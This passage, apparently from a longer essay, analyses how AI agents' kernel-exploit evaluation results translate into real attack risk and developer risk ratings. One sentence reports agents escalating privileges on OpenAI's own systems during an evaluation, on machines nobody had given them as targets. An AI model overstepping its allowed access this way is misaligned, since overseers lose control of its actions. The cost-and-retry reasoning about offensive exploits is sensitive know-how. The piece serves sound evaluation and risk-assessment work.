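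Another OpenAI test suggests how much a different set-up can matter. Google's kernelCTF programme, which supplied some of ExploitGym's tasks, uses a hardened system that exposes less of the kernel to attack. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) reports that 21 of the root exploits worked there. That is about 2% of the 948 if OpenAI tried them all, which OpenNET does not say. OpenNET's account calls for some caution because it attributes the run to older models, whereas Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) and other reports name GPT-6 Cyber.

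The drop from 948 to 21 is a good reason not to apply the desktop result to a system with different settings. But 21 is still a large number, given that contestants demonstrated 26 root exploits in kernelCTF in all of 2026, according to OpenNET. The 98% failure rate gives limited reassurance to a defender whose system resembles Google's, because an attacker needs only one exploit that works.

The agents' search method may carry over to real devices better than the exploits do. Nothing in the published results suggests that agents can search only the standard kernel, and fewer people have usually checked a device maker's own drivers. If the maker publishes the source code, someone could run the same kind of search on it. Only a test on such a kernel could show how many flaws the search would find, and at what cost.

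An exploit may also work on only one build or on many. Linux Magazine's *AI Helped Develop a Linux Exploit* describes one that Lee Jia Jie, a researcher at the security company Star Labs, wrote with help from AI. It worked on one distribution, needed certain optional kernel features and relied on fixed memory positions that would differ elsewhere. By contrast, The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”* quotes a description of another AI-assisted root exploit as "very stable and straightforward" across distributions. An evaluator cannot tell which kind an agent has produced from the fact that it gained root once, but can find out with little effort by running the finished exploit on several other builds.

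### The rest of the attack

All 948 exploits start from an ordinary account on the machine. An attacker without one has more to do, and root may not be the end of the attack either. The effect is easiest to see with numbers, so suppose that someone wants to steal records from a parking company's payment terminals. These probabilities are invented:

| Step | Invented chance of success, once the earlier steps have worked |
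|---|---|
| Get an ordinary account on a terminal from outside | 10% |
| Go from that account to root | 60% |
| Copy the records before staff notice | 50% |

The chance that the whole attack works is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50, or 3%. An evaluator who gives the agent an ordinary account measures only the 60% chance of gaining root. If a better model always gained root, the chance of the whole attack working would rise only to 5%, because getting in would still fail nine times in ten.

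The same numbers can support a more worrying conclusion. An employee, or someone who has bought a stolen password, already has an account and so has a 30% chance of gaining root. An outsider who can make ten independent attempts to get in has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), which raises the chance of completing the whole attack to about 20%. A test that starts from a foothold is therefore directly relevant to attackers who already have access, while an outsider's chance of completing the step it omits depends on how many attempts they can make.

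Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each probability assumes the situation that the previous step leaves. Test designers tend to provide a better foothold than a real attacker would have. Codex had a reliable channel to the television, whereas a break-in through a browser flaw might have left it with a connection that failed every few minutes. The true chance of gaining root would then be lower than the measured one, even on the same television.

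The last step is to consider defenders, whom most of these tests leave out. OpenAI's kernel run had the built-in defences on, but the published accounts don't mention anyone watching the machines for signs of an attack. Monitoring matters a lot for kernel exploits because a failed one can crash the whole computer. In a test environment, the agent starts a fresh copy and tries again, but at a company, a second unexplained crash might lead someone to disconnect the machine. An exploit that works in one try out of five would pass many tests, but most attackers who used it on a monitored system would set off an alarm before it worked.

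### Why a low success rate can still matter

People who worry about these results can fairly answer much of this caution by pointing out that an attacker needs the agent to build a working exploit only once and can then use it without the agent. After that, the agent's 44% or 5% success rate at building exploits no longer matters, but how reliably the finished exploit runs does.

An agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. GPT-5.5's runs on ExploitGym cost $34.55 on average in May, so 100 attempts at that price would cost about $3,500. According to OpenNET, hacking contests pay between $20,000 and $70,000 for a comparable kernel exploit. But if the flaw isn't exploitable, the true success rate is zero and more attempts won't help.

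Many devices of one model run exactly the same software, so one exploit may work on all of them. In the parking example, the outcomes for the 10,000 identical terminals are therefore not independent. If an exploit has a 50% chance of working on that model, the average outcome is 5,000 compromised terminals, but the likely outcomes are close to none and close to all 10,000. A security team that plans for the average would be planning for a result that rarely happens. The differences that matter here are in the terminals' software and settings, so an update that reaches only some of them would protect only those.

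Test scores can also understate what an agent can do. Evaluators stop runs to save time or money, and they may not find the instructions and tools that draw out a model's best work, a process researchers call elicitation. A score from a short test with a plain scaffold is therefore a lower bound on the agent's ability, as Kang and colleagues' longer runs showed.

However, the score is a lower bound only for the conditions of the test. Limits on the agent lower a score, while help from the designers and a weakened target raise it, so an evaluator has to consider both effects before calling a score conservative.

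New models are another reason not to rely on a low score for long. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws the model had found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, and it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more cases. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was a fair summary of the evidence at the time, but it didn't predict how well Mythos Preview could write exploits.

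Agents have also escalated their privileges on machines that nobody had given them as targets. OpenAI and Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems*, report that agents did this on OpenAI's own systems during an evaluation in July 2026.

### Skilled and unskilled hands

A report by the security company VulnCheck, cited by The Hacker News, describes AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities as a growing risk because novices now need little or no technical skill to find flaws. OpenAI's kernel run is weak evidence that this also applies to developing exploits. The agents did most of the work, but OpenAI's staff designed a system with several kinds of agent, gave it a budget of over a million dollars and had specialists review the output. The television trial also depended on people who could recognise a mistake in an exploit.

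The best test would compare two groups of beginners on the same targets, one with an agent and one with ordinary tools and an internet connection. The difference in their success rates would measure what the agent added. Testing an agent alone can give a partial answer, since a beginner who only has to type a goal and wait needs no skill. But the beginner would still have to set up the target, pay for the run and tell a real success from a simulated one. Safety filters may also stop the attempt, as they did in most cases for GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym.

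Using a finished exploit takes much less skill than building one. If a specialist working with an agent writes a reliable script and someone publishes it, a beginner may be able to run it without understanding how it works. Unskilled attackers can become more dangerous this way without using an agent themselves. A study that gave agents to beginners and measured only the exploits they built would not measure this effect.

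### How results become risk ratings

AI developers use results like these to judge how dangerous a model could be and decide who should have access to it. OpenAI does this through its Preparedness Framework. Bot Mutiny reports that the company rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level, up from "High" for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

This kind of rating is a judgement about a model's abilities, and no single score settles it. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the same rating because it judged the model able to attack many well-protected systems largely by itself. The kernel run is strong evidence that agents running on GPT-6 Cyber can find and exploit flaws without constant guidance. It is weaker evidence that they can attack many systems, because all 948 exploits attack one program. The evidence that they can attack well-protected systems is also weaker, because so few of the exploits appear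 to have worked in Google's hardened set-up. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, which widens the range of software, but for those Bot Mutiny mentions evidence and reproducible tests, not working exploits.

A few well-checked successes can show that a model has an ability, even if it fails most of the time. Showing that it lacks the ability takes far more work. An evaluator would need about 380 attempts without a success to bring the upper end of the Wilson interval below 1%, and an attacker with a 1% success rate and a few thousand dollars would still have a good chance of getting in. So a company can reasonably give a model the highest rating even though Irregular found no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets.

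The drawback of this imbalance is that a success can raise a rating even if it depended on unusually generous conditions. The AI Security Institute disclosed that a set-up error had given agents extra access in Zero Energy, so readers can allow for it. Institutes like this one give developers an outside check. They usually test with safeguards switched off, as developers do, so their results are better for rating capability than for forecasting public misuse.

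To estimate the actual risk, a developer also has to consider who can use the model, what its safeguards block, how many people would want to misuse it and how much damage they could do. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first made GPT-6 Cyber available only to a small group of approved customers, out of concern that it could greatly increase cyberattacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the limits that security researchers set. Neither measure makes the model less capable, so the rating stays at Critical, but fewer people can use that capability for an attack. If someone stole the model's weights, the restriction on customers would no longer help, and the capability rating would be the better guide to the danger.
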